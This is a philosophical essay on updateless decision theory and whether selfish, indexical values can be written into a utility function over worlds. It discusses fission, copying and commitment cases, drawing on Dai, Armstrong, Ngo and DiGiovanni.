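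A commenter replied to Dai that even an indexically selfish person would want to commit, before opening their eyes, to taking Left. Dai agreed, but said that a person who hadn't committed could answer that Right was now the rational choice given their values. He didn't know how to respond to that unless someone could show that such values were mistaken. The commenter accepted this, and suggested that the person could adopt UDT from that moment on, with a utility function that counted only copies who had failed to commit and had seen the bomb. The commenter thought UDT would then choose Right. Dai saw nothing wrong with the proposal, but pointed out that the person would no longer be indexically selfish, but selfish in a new and possibly alien way. They might want to think for a long time before agreeing to that change, and UDT wouldn't fit their values in the meantime.

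The exchange ended with an attempt at a general conversion, which evaluates the selfish utility function with each agent in turn as "me" and adds up the results. The total depends only on the world, and in simple cases like Bomb an indexically selfish agent would prefer to commit itself to maximising this total. The conversion runs into difficulty when there are two agents that the utility function doesn't distinguish but whose decisions may still differ.

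Suppose agent 1 can take $10 from agent 2, but loses $1 of it in the process. Agent 1 gains $9 and agent 2 loses $10, so the total falls by $1 and the converted utility function ranks taking the money below leaving it. If the agents' decisions are linked and each can take from the other, a selfish agent would also leave the money, because it would gain $9 and lose $10. If the decisions aren't linked, agent 1 can gain $9 without losing anything, but the utility function still ranks taking the money lower because it gives agent 1's money no special weight. So the conversion preserves selfish behaviour when the agents must decide alike, but may not when they can decide differently. Stuart Armstrong's 2014 proposal is a more developed attempt to write selfishness into UDT.

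### Indexical values as an open problem

By 2023, Dai was less confident about the theory as a whole. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he listed seven unsolved problems and wrote that he wasn't sure UDT was even on the right track. The first problem was that indexical values are not reflectively consistent. UDT avoids this only by using a kind of utility function that assumes the agent has no such values. Humans seem to have them, and Dai didn't know what humans should do about them.

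One commenter pointed out that other values also lead to inconsistency if the agent updates. If Omega's game is played for a famine relief fund, an altruist who updates on the coin toss will refuse to pay, even though they wanted beforehand to guarantee payment. But the altruist can solve the problem by adopting UDT without changing what they want, whereas an indexically selfish person can't. In Dai's view, keeping causal decision theory isn't a stable alternative, because anyone who could modify themselves would have an incentive to give up both the theory and the indexical values.

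Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents called infra-Bayesianism, saw less of a problem. Her theory allows agents that care only about their own observations, but copies that exist at the same time then value one another equally. She argued that it is always sensible to commit to caring about your copies and irrational not to. She compared this irrationality to hyperbolic discounting, in which a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow but also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Such a person disagrees with their later self, and Kosoy thought rational agents should settle both kinds of disagreement by internal negotiation.

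Her argument is persuasive before the copying, when the egoist expects to gain from an agreement. But the chooser in Dai's case already knows that it will pay and the other copy will benefit. If it never made the agreement, it can give the same answer as the person looking at the bomb. Dai replied to Kosoy that most of his seven problems still seemed wide open.

Another participant asked whether some indexical values might be consistent. If you can't tell whether you are an original or a copy, you could follow the original's interests. In the counterfactual mugging, this gives you a reason to pay if Omega makes its prediction by simulating you, since you may be the simulation and the original may stand to win $10,000. Someone objected that it isn't always clear which instance is the original. The proposer suggested falling back on whichever successor the original would have chosen. This rule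 makes the copies agree, but it requires a copy that knows it is a copy to work for someone else. The proposer wasn't sure that the result still counted as indexical, although it could be selfish in the everyday sense.

In later comments, Dai has said that he no longer fully endorses UDT, though he still prefers it to any other specific theory he knows. He has called its exclusion of indexical values an implicit and not entirely intentional assumption, and he doesn't see how to remove it without losing what makes updatelessness attractive. He is also unsure whether we ought to have indexical values. The exclusion has troubled him less for artificial agents, since he sees no good reason to give them selfish values.

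People may be able to make the change only in part. A March 2024 comment under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, apparently also by Dai, divides a person into a conscious part, which can change by adopting new ideas, and a subconscious part, which nobody yet knows how to rewrite at will. The conscious part might decide to become updateless and give up its indexical values. It would still have to defer to the subconscious much of the time, but it could take charge for important decisions.

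## Ways of writing self-interest into an updateless utility function

UDT can't use a goal whose beneficiary depends on who is thinking about it. It needs a number for each world, and there are several ways to get one from self-interest. As before, V(w, *i*) is how well world w goes for person *i*. Any rule that specifies whose welfare counts in each world, and how to combine it if several people count, turns V into a utility function U(w). In everyday life each world has only one candidate, so every sensible rule gives the same answers. The rules can give different answers when the agent has copies or doesn't exist in some of the worlds.

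A gamble shows how much the choice of rule matters. An agent has 1 unit of welfare, which it can keep or stake on a 1% chance of success. Success gives it 50 units and creates 999 duplicates with 50 units each. Without the duplicates, this is the single-instance gamble that a self-interested agent refused.

### A fixed description of one person

One rule favours whoever fits a description D that the agent has from the start:

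U(w) = V(w, d(w)),

where d(w) is the person in world w who fits D. If nobody in w fits, U(w) is some constant *c*.

This is Dai's fixed design. The description can be a short piece of history, such as "the child born to these parents on this date", which stays true of Anna at every age. She doesn't need to know that she fits it. If she is unsure whether she was adopted, her prior includes worlds where she was and worlds where she wasn't.

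The rule fails when two people fit the description equally well. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a 2014 post by the LessWrong user Beluga, describes a machine, the Incubator, that creates people in indistinguishable cells. Suppose it creates two identical people, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. Both must make the same choice about a deal that takes 1 unit from the person in Room 1 and gives 3 units to the person in Room 2. Neither knows which room they are in, so each has an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 3, and each has a selfish reason to accept. But a description of their bodies and memories fits both of them, so d(w) is undefined. If we add "in Room 1" to the description, both people refuse the deal, and the one in Room 2 gives up 3 units for someone else's sake.

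For the gamble, D can describe the person who stakes the unit. The duplicates then have no weight, success is worth 50 units, and the agent refuses. This way of writing self-interest supports the objection to large risks, and its answer doesn't depend on the number of duplicates.

### A pointer to the body that decides

Another rule uses the kind of pointer that commenters suggested to Dai, and favours whatever body runs the decision procedure:

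U(w) = V(w, b(w)),

where b(w) is that body in world w. Stuart Armstrong, discussing his October 2014 post on selfishness in UDT, called a preference for the physical being in which the utility function resides the simplest extension of ordinary selfishness.

It is unclear where the pointer should point when a second body starts running the same procedure. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a machine scans a traveller on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. The traveller will die of a heart attack within days, while the replica will live for another forty years. The traveller's prospects are therefore a few days of life if the pointer stays with the body on Earth, or forty years if it moves to the replica. Parfit thought that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, which suggests that a pointer fixed to one body misses something the traveller has reason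 to care about.

Another problem arises if Omega predicts Anna's choice by simulating her. Omega's computer then runs the procedure too, so b(w) could be the computer. We could exclude computers, but then the rule would also exclude Anna if she became a digital person.

If the pointer stays with the original body, the agent refuses the gamble, as it does with a fixed description. If the pointer picks out every body that runs the procedure, it picks out a thousand bodies when the gamble succeeds, and the agent needs some way to combine their welfare.

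### Adding up every copy

The most inclusive rule counts all of the agent's copies and later continuations:

U(w) = Σ V(w, *j*),

where the sum runs over all such people *j* in world w. It scores the deal between the two rooms at 3 − 1 = 2, so both occupants accept.

Summing over copies also reverses the agent's decision about the gamble. Success is worth 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 units, so a 1% chance of it is worth 500, and the agent stakes its unit even though it will probably lose and cares only about itself and its copies. An agent that averaged over its copies would also accept the deal between the rooms, but it would value success at 50 units and refuse the gamble. Both agents could reasonably call themselves selfish, but the summing agent values success a thousand times as highly.

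Armstrong gave a case that favours averaging. In it, you are a digital person about to eat a chocolate bar, stub a toe and play an absorbing game, and several computers will run the same program of you doing this. The number of computers changes from moment to moment, but you can't detect the changes. An agent that sums over its copies would pay to have more computers running during the chocolate and fewer during the stubbed toe. A commenter replied that paying would make sense if the copies were distinguishable, but found the case harder if they were not.

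In the same discussion, Armstrong claimed that UDT forces selfish agents who don't know which copy they are to behave as if they cared about all their copies. For example, if two copies' decisions are linked and a choice brings one copy *a* units and the other *b*, a selfish agent with an even chance of being either expects (*a* + *b*)/2. An agent that cares about both copies values the choice at *a* + *b*, which is always twice as much, so the two agents prefer the same choices.

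The commenter objected that these are different values, because a selfish agent stops caring about the other copy once it learns which copy it is. Armstrong agreed that the two values would lead to different actions under causal decision theory if the agent had not committed itself beforehand. An updateless agent keeps to its policy, so learning which copy it is doesn't change its behaviour.

However, the claim doesn't determine whether to sum or average. As Armstrong pointed out, summing and averaging give different results only when the agent compares worlds with different numbers of people. The gamble requires such a comparison, because an agent that averages would divide by a thousand if the gamble succeeds and by one if it fails. Many large risks do too, since a vast future may contain many more copies of the agent than a small one.

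### When one person divides into two

Philosophers have studied a closely related question by imagining that surgeons divide your brain and transplant the halves into two bodies. Each half is enough to preserve your memories and character. Philosophers call the two people who wake up Lefty and Righty. You can't be identical to both, because they are different people, and neither has a better claim to be you. On a common view, you therefore cease to exist, although you would have survived if only one transplant had succeeded.

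A utility function could follow this view by counting your continuation if you have exactly one, and treating a world where you have two as a world without you. Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, describes a case that makes this hard to accept, in which anyone who wakes up after the operation will suffer terrible torture. If dividing meant ceasing to exist, you could avoid the torture by making sure both transplants succeeded, but it would be irrational to think you had gained anything by this.

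Parfit (1993) concluded that identity is a one-one relation but what matters in survival need not be. In his view, your relation to each of the resulting people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. If so, a self-interested utility function should count both Lefty and Righty, but it could do so in more than one way. The table below shows what averaging and adding imply if a year of good life counts as 1 and a year of torture as −1.

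| Outcome | Lefty's years | Righty's years | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Lefty survives | 40 good | none | 40 | 40 |
| Both survive, Righty for less time | 40 good | 20 good | 30 | 60 |
| Both survive equally long | 40 good | 40 good | 40 | 80 |
| Only Lefty survives, to torture | 10 of torture | none | −10 | −10 |
| Both survive, to torture | 10 of torture | 9 of torture | −9.5 | −19 |

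*Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?* (Gustafsson and Kosonen 2022) argues against averaging. Your relation to Lefty is the same whether or not Righty exists, so it should be worth as much to you in both cases. If Righty lives for 20 good years, that is also good for you, so adding Righty can't make the outcome worse. Extending Righty's life from 20 to 40 good years then makes it better. So two survivors with 40 years each are better for you than one survivor with 40 years, but averaging ranks these outcomes equally.

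The argument assumes that the value of your relation to one survivor isn't affected by the existence of another. Someone who cares about being unique would reject this premise. Even if we accept it, it doesn't follow that we should sum over survivors. The argument is consistent with any function that goes up when a survivor's life improves and never goes down when another survivor with a good life appears. Such a function could go up more and more slowly as the number of survivors grows.

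Adding also has the unwelcome implication that enough continuations with lives barely worth living are better for you than one excellent life. If the excellent life is worth 40 units, a thousand continuations worth 0.05 units each would total 50. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that you could avoid this by ranking some excellent lives above any number of mediocre ones. They also allow that the conclusion may be true, though hard to believe.

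They remark that, if adding is right, becoming a digital person and then splitting many times would be "prudentially good in the extreme". Self-interest would then not make an agent cautious about large risks. Suppose you can expect a life worth 40 units, but could give it up for a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a billion digital people with lives worth 40 units each. The gamble has an expected value of 40,000 units, so an agent that adds would take it and almost certainly die.

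The torture cases count against averaging more directly. Ross (2014) introduced them in *Divided we fall* to show that division conflicts with ordinary ethical thinking, and Noonan reports the argument in detail. You have no important reason to prefer an operation after which Lefty suffers ten years of torture and Righty nine to one that leaves a single survivor who suffers ten. Ross then adds a coin toss to decide whether Lefty or Righty gets the nine years. Each now faces an expected 9.5 years instead of 10, so if you care about your own future, you seem to have a reason to choose the operation with more total torture. An agent that averages would choose it, while one that adds would not.

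Noonan replies on behalf of David Lewis's view that two people share your body before the operation and separate afterwards. Before they separate, neither can single itself out in thought. Each can think "one of us will suffer for ten years and the other for nine", but can't ask "will it be me who suffers for ten?" So neither expects 9.5 years of torture, and the supposed reason to choose the operation disappears. Afterwards, Righty can truly say "I would have suffered more if there had been only one of us", but nobody could have had that thought in time to act on it.

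This answers Ross's argument well and removes one motive for averaging. However, an updateless agent still has to score the outcome before the operation, and people who can think only as "we" need a way to combine their interests. Adding those interests up is the natural choice, but if two people already share your body, it is easy to count the same experience twice.

Briggs and Nolan develop this problem in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*. Six people are about to share a pie with six slices. The first slice gives a person 32 units of enjoyment and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so the whole pie gives 63. One of the six is due to be divided into a hundred people next week. On Lewis's view, a hundred people already share that body, and all of them would enjoy the pie. If the other five give up their slices, they lose 5 × 32 = 160 units, and the hundred gain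 100 × 31 = 3,100. Anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should therefore give the hundred the whole pie.

Their argument is about impartial ethics, but a selfish sum can go wrong in the same way. Suppose Anna will divide into a hundred people next week if a coin lands heads, and will stay as she is if it lands tails. Today she can arrange to have a treat worth 1 unit this week on heads, or one worth 50 units this week on tails. If she adds up welfare person by person, the treat on heads is worth 100, because all hundred people will have it in their past, so she chooses it. She can avoid this by adding up the welfare of stages of life instead, which counts the week before the division only once. But this sum leaves something out if, as some philosophers think, the value of a life is more than the sum of its parts.

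Counting stages instead of people also avoids infinite totals. Briggs and Nolan discuss Lewis's example of a man who lives for 969 years and whose character and memories change completely every 137 years. If a person can't outlast such a change, every 137-year stretch of the man's life is a different person. These stretches overlap, and if time is infinitely divisible, there are infinitely many of them. Summing over people then gives an infinite total, so the agent can no longer compare policies by their sums.

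The agent must also specify whose continuations the sum includes. Gustafsson and Kosonen think it plausible that, after the operation, Lefty's relation to Righty's future doesn't contain what matters in survival. If so, Lefty's self-interest covers only Lefty, whereas the person before the operation had reason to care about both. To keep U(w) the same throughout, the sum has to include all continuations of the person who existed before the operation, and Lefty must go on valuing Righty on that person's behalf. The Incubator's two people have no such predecessor, so for them the sum must include copies as well as continuations.

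Philosophers still disagree about whether the operation shows that identity isn't what matters. In *Is What Matters Present in a Fission Scenario?*, Muñoz-Corcuera (2024) gives a conventionalist reply to a later paper in which Noonan argued that Parfit's argument fails. On one conventionalist view, which Briggs and Nolan describe, what counts as survival depends partly on people's own attitudes and their society's practices. A teleporter that destroys and rebuilds its passengers could therefore transport people in one society but kill them in another. Armstrong's post applies a similar approach directly to utility functions.

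### Armstrong's two selfish agents

Armstrong once argued that selfish updateless agents should bet like agents who care about average welfare. Beluga's post, and a commenter's refinement of it, seemed to show that they should instead bet like agents who care about total welfare. Armstrong concluded that there are two kinds of selfish agent.

In his version of the Incubator, the machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person on heads and two on tails. Everyone it creates can buy a coupon for £*x* that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. No one knows how the coin fell or how many people there are. The two people created on tails are called Jack and Roger, and the one person created on heads is equally likely to be either of them.

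Suppose Jack cares only about Jack. There is a probability of 1/4 that the coin lands heads and Jack exists, in which case he loses *x*. There is a probability of 1/4 that it lands heads and only Roger exists, which Jack scores at 0. There is a probability of 1/2 that it lands tails, in which case Jack gains 1 − *x*. The policy of buying is worth

1/4 × (−*x*) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − 3*x*/4,

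so he should buy at any price below about 67p.

But the people in the original problem are exact copies, and "Jack" and "Roger" are only labels. A selfish person could therefore see no difference between a world containing only him and one containing only a perfect copy of him. He would then score every heads world at −*x*, and buying would be worth 1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − *x*, so he should pay no more than 50p. The two agents disagree only about the case where the coin lands heads and the machine creates the other person.

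Armstrong argued that it is pointless to ask which of the two agents is really selfish. When we call someone selfish, we mean that they care about their future self and not about others, and we normally assume that they will have one future self at a time, which changes slowly. This gives us only the part of a utility function that covers worlds without copying. Both agents extend it consistently to the remaining worlds. Armstrong thought that theories of personal identity do the same, since each can be turned into a utility function that counts whoever the theory says is you. An agent that follows psychological continuity would use a destructive teleporter, while one that follows bodily continuity would not.

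He also thought that some puzzles about identity disappear when we ask about values instead. An old woman remembers being a lawyer but not being a student, though the lawyer remembered being the student. If memory makes someone the same person, the old woman is the lawyer and the lawyer is the student, but the old woman isn't the student. There is no contradiction, however, in the student caring about all three while the old woman cares only about herself and the lawyer. For UDT, though, these are two different utility functions, and a single policy for the whole life can maximise only one of them.

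A commenter doubted that it is pointless to ask who is really selfish. Two people who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds may still argue about a penguin, and that question may have a best answer even though their earlier agreement doesn't settle it. The objection weakens Armstrong's argument but doesn't refute it. He has shown that UDT can use either function, and someone who thinks one of them is the true extension of selfishness still has to say why.

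One way to justify paying 50p is to say "if I don't exist, I value the person who most closely resembles me". Armstrong compared this idea to Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory of identity. The commenter who had refined Beluga's argument asked what happens if two people resemble you equally, and why you should care about them only in worlds where you don't exist. Armstrong answered that he was describing a set of values, not claiming that anyone should have them. He thought that many people, if duplicated, would regard the duplicate whose choices they approved of as their true self.

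The same commenter found an inconsistency in another way of arriving at 50p. Someone who averages over all the people who might be "me", and ignores worlds that contain no such person, will pay up to 50p before learning their name. If they learn that they are Jack, they ignore the world with only Roger and will pay up to 67p, and likewise if they learn that they are Roger. So before learning their name they turn down a coupon at 60p, even though they know they will want it at that price whichever name they learn. Armstrong replied that this rule isn't a utility function over worlds, because it counts every heads world in full while the name is unknown and ignores half of them afterwards. Both of his own functions avoid the problem because they give each world a single score that doesn't change.

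### The value of worlds without the agent

The Jack who pays up to 67p assigns a utility of 0 to the world where he doesn't exist. Armstrong noted that any constant *c* would work, because buying a coupon doesn't affect whether Jack exists. The constant adds *c*/4 to the value of both buying and refusing, so it cancels out. The commenter pointed out that it wouldn't cancel if a decision changed the probability that the agent exists, and Armstrong agreed.

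Suppose policy R leaves the agent alive in 60% of worlds, with 10 units of welfare in each, and policy S leaves it alive in all worlds, with 7 units in each. If *c* is the value assigned to non-existence, R is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × *c*, and S is worth 7. When *c* is 0, R is worth 6, so S is better. When *c* is 5, R is worth 8, so R is better. The two policies are equally good when *c* is 2.5.

Someone who says "I don't care what happens in worlds where I don't exist" gives all those worlds the same score, *c*, but doesn't say how *c* compares with the value of being alive. Setting *c* to 0 doesn't settle this, because someone still has to decide which kind of life also counts as 0. If we subtract 5 from the value of every life but leave non-existence at 0, R is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 and S is worth 2, so the preference changes.

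The agent might ignore the worlds where it doesn't exist and compare policies only by how well it does in the rest. R would then beat S by 10 to 7. But S would also lose to a policy that gave the agent 8 units in one world out of a million and killed it in all the others, and hardly anyone would call that policy self-interested. This rule also departs from UDT, because it rescales the probabilities by a different amount for each policy.

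Averaging over copies raises the same question within a single world. A commenter under Armstrong's post observed that an agent who cares about average welfare would feed one of its copies to alligators if the others gained enough. Suppose two copies have 5 units each, and sacrificing one would give the other 8. The average among the living would rise from 5 to 8. But a selfish agent that doesn't know which copy it is has an even chance of being eaten. If being eaten counts as 0, its expected welfare would fall from 5 to 4, so it refuses. It would be indifferent if being eaten counted as 2.

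The value of *c* affects whether the agent accepts large risks to its life. Suppose the alternative to S is a 10% chance of 50 units, with non-existence otherwise. The gamble is worth 5 + 0.9 × *c*. The agent keeps its 7 units if *c* is 0, but gambles if *c* is 5, because the gamble is then worth 9.5. An agent with a fixed description or a pointer must choose *c* for worlds where nobody fits the description or no body runs the procedure, and an agent that averages must choose it for worlds with nobody to average over. For an agent that adds up its copies' scores, *c* is already 0 because an empty sum is 0. Such an agent is reluctant to risk its only copy for a modest gain, but it has a reason to gamble for any additional copy with a positive score.

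## Whether a self-interested agent should keep to a policy chosen before it knew who it was

A self-interested person usually starts from a wish that things go well for *her*, and she learns that she is Anna the same way she learns everything else. This wish differs from a utility function that favours Anna, Anna's body or Anna's copies, which can be written down before anyone observes anything. UDT evaluates policies from the prior, before any observation. If she has to set aside "I am Anna" too, she doesn't know whether she will turn out to be Anna, Boris or someone else, so her self-interest gives her a reason to care about all of them. The objection to large risks would then fail, because it relied on an agent that counts only one person's share of the benefits.

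### An equal chance of being anyone

Each occupant of the Incubator's two rooms had a selfish reason to accept the deal between them, because neither knew who would lose 1 unit and who would gain 3. Someone who doesn't yet know whether she is Anna or Boris has the same reason to accept such a deal between Anna and Boris, even if she cares only about herself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, similarly describe UDT as utilitarian welfare maximisation applied to your possible selves.

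The economist John Harsanyi made this idea famous in the 1950s. He argued that a moral judgement about a society is the choice a self-interested person would make with an equal chance of being anyone in it, taking on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If world w contains N people, each has a chance of 1/N of being you, so your expected welfare in w is

(1/N) × Σ V(w, *i*),

where the sum runs over everyone in w and V(w, *i*) is how well w goes for person *i*. This is average welfare. An updateless agent would then weight each world's average by the world's prior probability.

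The result is an average because Harsanyi's chooser is certain to be someone. The chooser expects 6 units of welfare in a world of ten people with 6 units each, and 4 units in a world of thirty people with 4 units each. The larger world has twice the total welfare, but the chooser's chances are divided among three times as many people.

A self-interested chooser will rank worlds by total welfare only if the chooser might not exist. Suppose there are thirty possible people and only ten of them exist in the small world, so the chooser has a one-in-three chance of existing there. If non-existence counts as 0, the small world is worth 6/3 = 2 units to the chooser and the large world is still worth 4, so the ranking follows the totals. If non-existence counts as 3, the two worlds tie. Deriving concern for total welfare from self-interest therefore requires assuming a fixed list of possible people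 and a value for non-existence.

With a fixed population, considering average welfare is enough to restore the case for risk. Take the earlier gamble, in which one agent gives up 1 unit for a 1% chance of 10^10 units for everyone together, and suppose that ten billion people would share the gain equally. Before the agent knows who it is, it has a one in ten billion chance of being the person who gives up the unit, so it expects to lose 10^−10 units. Success would raise average welfare by 1 unit, so it expects to gain 0.01 units. The expected gain is a hundred million times the expected loss, the same ratio that an impartial agent finds. Once the agent learns that it is the one who must give up 1 unit, it expects to get only 0.01 units in return, and it wishes it could refuse.

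Harsanyi's reasoning applies to an agent whose preference is indexical, meaning that it cares about whoever it turns out to be, but not to an agent that has always favoured a named person. If an agent's utility function is simply Anna's welfare, forgetting that it is Anna doesn't make it care about Boris. It would still want Anna to keep her unit, and it would want Boris, if he followed the same function, to give Anna whatever he had.

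### Freezing values or rewinding them

Dai's narrowing agent stops caring about people who haven't made the same observations, so its choices can depend on whether it uses its present values or earlier ones. It began by caring about 1,024 people, and each of ten observations halved that number, so it now cares only about itself. Suppose it can give up 1 unit for a 1% chance of giving all 1,024 people 50 units each. The expected benefit is half a unit for each person it cares about, so with its present values it refuses. With the values it had one observation ago, it cares about two people and breaks even. With the values it had two observations ago, it cares about four people and accepts. With its original values, the expected benefit is 512 units.

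In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai asked which of these values a person should keep. An artificial agent of this kind would judge the question by its current values and freeze them. People don't have to do this, because they judge their own ways of deciding by something Dai called "normativity" or "philosophy". They might conclude that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and the remedy would be to rewind their values to an earlier point. If that point came before their first observation, they would no longer be selfish. A third possibility Dai mentioned is to keep an "irrational" decision theory because we value having one that isn't too alien.

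In Dai's example, a full rewind ends selfishness because Dai stipulated, to make the example concrete, that the agent started out caring about everyone. Real people may not have started out that way. If an agent only ever cared about its own perceptions, rewinding makes it impartial only if we add Harsanyi's assumption that it has an equal chance of being each person.

Freezing the prior at the present moment is arbitrary. In 2024 Dai imagined someone who resolves today that, if they ever decide updatelessness is correct, they will use today's prior rather than their prior at that time. When that day comes, they could reason that at 15 they would have made the same resolution if they had known about the idea. Since only an accident prevented it, they could act as if they had made it then. Nothing obvious stops them from going back to an even earlier prior.

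One commenter was not persuaded that an earlier self should have this authority. Later selves know more, and they tend to describe the change as finding out who they should have been. Few people would want their ten-year-old self to have fixed their values. But this is also an argument against freezing one's present values, because the present self will one day be an earlier self who knew less.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took a middle position in a 2022 exchange with Dai. He would want to go on caring about his copies after learning which one he was, but he saw no particular reason to undo changes in his preferences that had already happened. He argued that if your preferences are about to turn into either A or B at random, you should be willing to give something up to have them become a suitable mixture of A and B instead, because the mixture serves your current preferences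 better than a lottery between the two.

A commenter replied that the future selves might make many of the mutually beneficial trades anyway, because their decisions are linked. Much of what freezing adds would then be one-way transfers from selves well placed to help to selves well placed to receive help, and some selves would predictably lose. That seems right, and the chooser in Dai's copying case is one of the losers. The commenter still thought the arrangement was good, but a self that has lost by it can reasonably ask why it should go along.

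### How an agent that doesn't know who it is can know what it wants

Richard Ngo, who has written about several versions of UDT, found something suspicious in how the theory treats beliefs and values. To make a decision, an agent goes back to an earlier state of knowledge, finds the policy that looks best from there, and applies it to its present situation. But it judges the policy by its current utility function. Ngo asked how the agent is meant to know what it cares about if it goes back so far that it doesn't know who or where it is.

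Ngo considered several repairs. In one, the earlier agent could choose a policy that takes the later agent's utility function as an input, along with its observations. The earlier agent would then have to serve all the utility functions it might end up with, and there is no standard way to add the utilities of different agents. Ngo decided that the agent has to go back to its earlier beliefs and its earlier preferences, including those about how its values should develop. He thought this made UDT more like an ethical theory.

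In Ngo's example, lollipops are easy to make in one world and paperclips are easy to make in another. You want paperclips but live in the world where they are hard to make. Someone who wants lollipops tells you that, before learning which world this was, they committed to giving all their resources to paperclip-makers in the paperclip world if paperclip-makers would do the same for them here. Ngo thought that, under UDT, you should give them all your resources. If an agent is also uncertain about its own values, it faces a similar demand to serve the values it would have had in worlds where it wanted something easier to get.

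Another commenter worried that an agent that gives up resources in such cases will lose them to any world its prior makes attractive enough. Ngo answered that he wasn't defending every such transfer, and that it would be absurd to hand everything to someone who wants to maximise pain just because pain takes few resources to produce. A further commenter said that the original theory assumed preferences that never change, so an agent should treat any drift in its utility function as an error and ignore it.

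The problem of adding different people's utilities also arises for a self-interested agent that doesn't know who it is. Suppose a policy loses you 2 units if you turn out to be Anna and gains you 3 if you are Boris. With equal chances, it is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 units. But if each of Boris's units should count half as much as each of Anna's, it is worth 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.25. Harsanyi's argument needs a common scale, and you can't get one just from not knowing who you are.

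Ngo's repair also makes impartiality less certain. An early self might approve of each later person looking after their own interests, much as a parent might want each of their children to be self-reliant. Rewinding to that self's preferences would then leave the later person free to be selfish. Rewinding leads to impartiality only if the early self wants its successors to maximise the average. Not knowing which successor it will become gives it a reason to want this only if it expects to be one of them.

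### No commitment was made

Anthony DiGiovanni rejects the idea that you should keep to a policy chosen before you knew who you were. In his view, an earlier perspective has no authority over you if you never occupied it. His 2024 defence of updating starts from a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem that seems to show that updating is irrational.

On Sunday, scientists toss a fair coin and offer Beauty a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. They then put her to sleep and wake her once if the coin landed heads or twice if it landed tails, and she never remembers an earlier waking. At each waking, they offer her a second bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

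The first bet has an expected value of $1.50, so she takes it. If she follows SIA, she gives heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes. She also knows that on tails she will make the same choice twice, so accepting the second bet would win her $12 in all. That bet then has an expected value of 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12, or about $1.67, so she takes it too. Together, the two bets lose her $2 whether the coin lands heads ($17 − $19) or tails (−$14 + $12).

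DiGiovanni's reply depends on whether Beauty can commit herself on Sunday. If she can, she should commit to refusing the second bet, and then nobody can exploit her. If she can't, the Sunday bet is in the past by the time she wakes. She now believes that tails is likely enough to make the second bet a good one, and she has no reason to decline it. The sure loss comes from two decisions made with different information, and she couldn't control both at either time.

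In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni bases this on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality. On this view, you today and you tomorrow are different decision-makers. The two mostly share values, but today's plans affect what is rational for you tomorrow only in the way that another person's plans would. Two stages of one person can each act sensibly and still do badly as a pair, just as two people can.

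He also distinguishes an intention from a commitment. In the case known as Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him once you arrive. If you can bind yourself to pay, you should. But deciding in the desert that you will pay doesn't bind you, and once you are in the city, paying only costs you money. DiGiovanni compares this to a demand made of your mother. Suppose she values your survival as much as you do and meets you both in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, because you are already safe.

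One objection is that people keep to their intentions all the time. DiGiovanni answers that usually nothing important has changed since they formed the intention, or something else helps them keep to it. Someone who has worked up the will to go to the gym finds it easier to exercise than to turn round, and someone who has promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. He finds it hard to imagine a similar feeling towards a predictor that has already made its decision.

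These arguments apply especially strongly to a policy chosen before the agent knew who it was. The hitchhiker really was in the desert, but nobody was ever uncertain whether they were Anna or Boris, so there was no one to make the commitment or for Anna to let down. DiGiovanni accepts that a hypothetical predecessor, choosing a plan without knowing its identity, would regard Anna's behaviour as a mistake, but he doesn't think that this perspective is hers.

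Dai denied that his case rested on a commitment. He said that if his future self followed something like UDT, it would be because that self thought it right, according to its best understanding of philosophy. He also found it odd to care only about the actual world yet want to bind your later self, since the later self knows more about which world is actual. DiGiovanni replied that the later self has different incentives because of what it knows. In the desert, the hitchhiker gains if the driver predicts payment, but once in the city, the hitchhiker gains by keeping the money. Dai could make more sense of this if all possible worlds were real and you came to care only about the ones you might be in, but that seemed to him a strange way to be altruistic.

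Their disagreement isn't really about egoism, because an altruist can also care only about the actual world, as DiGiovanni does. Such an altruist still accepts an ordinary gamble with a small chance of an enormous benefit to everyone. DiGiovanni's view thus lets a selfish person reject the demand to become impartial, but it gives an impartial person no reason to be cautious about such gambles.

### Committing oneself now

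One answer to DiGiovanni is to make the missing commitment. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes a single general commitment to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to. Someone who adopts it pays the driver and ignores blackmailers who threaten only people they expect to pay. The author thinks people can do this, as they do when they tell themselves to get up early and then get up. The author concedes that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep to the commitment if it meant dying.

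This is attractive for future cases, and DiGiovanni partly agrees. He thinks an agent able to modify itself should become updateless with respect to the prior it has at that moment. But whoever makes the commitment already knows who she is. If Anna makes it today for selfish reasons, she will commit to policies that serve Anna, because the commitment fixes her current values and doesn't restore earlier ones. She will cooperate with predictors and with her future copies, but she will still turn down a gamble if she expects to lose more from it than she gains.

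Dai also suggested that if agents that can modify themselves tend to become updateless and drop their indexical values, most decision-makers in the universe, counted moment by moment, will descend from agents that did so. He thought it would be strange if updating were correct and almost nobody did it. DiGiovanni did not find this strange, because predecessors had bound those agents to a policy and none had bound him. Dai conceded that updating might be right for people with indexical values, and that we might be among the few who have them. Whether we should have them remains an open question.

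### Which agents would keep their own rule

If impartial agents were the only ones that could be reflectively consistent, that would be a reason to rewind. Demski and colleagues studied which agents would not change their own decision rule. They say one stage of an agent trusts another if the first wouldn't prefer to modify the second, given the chance.

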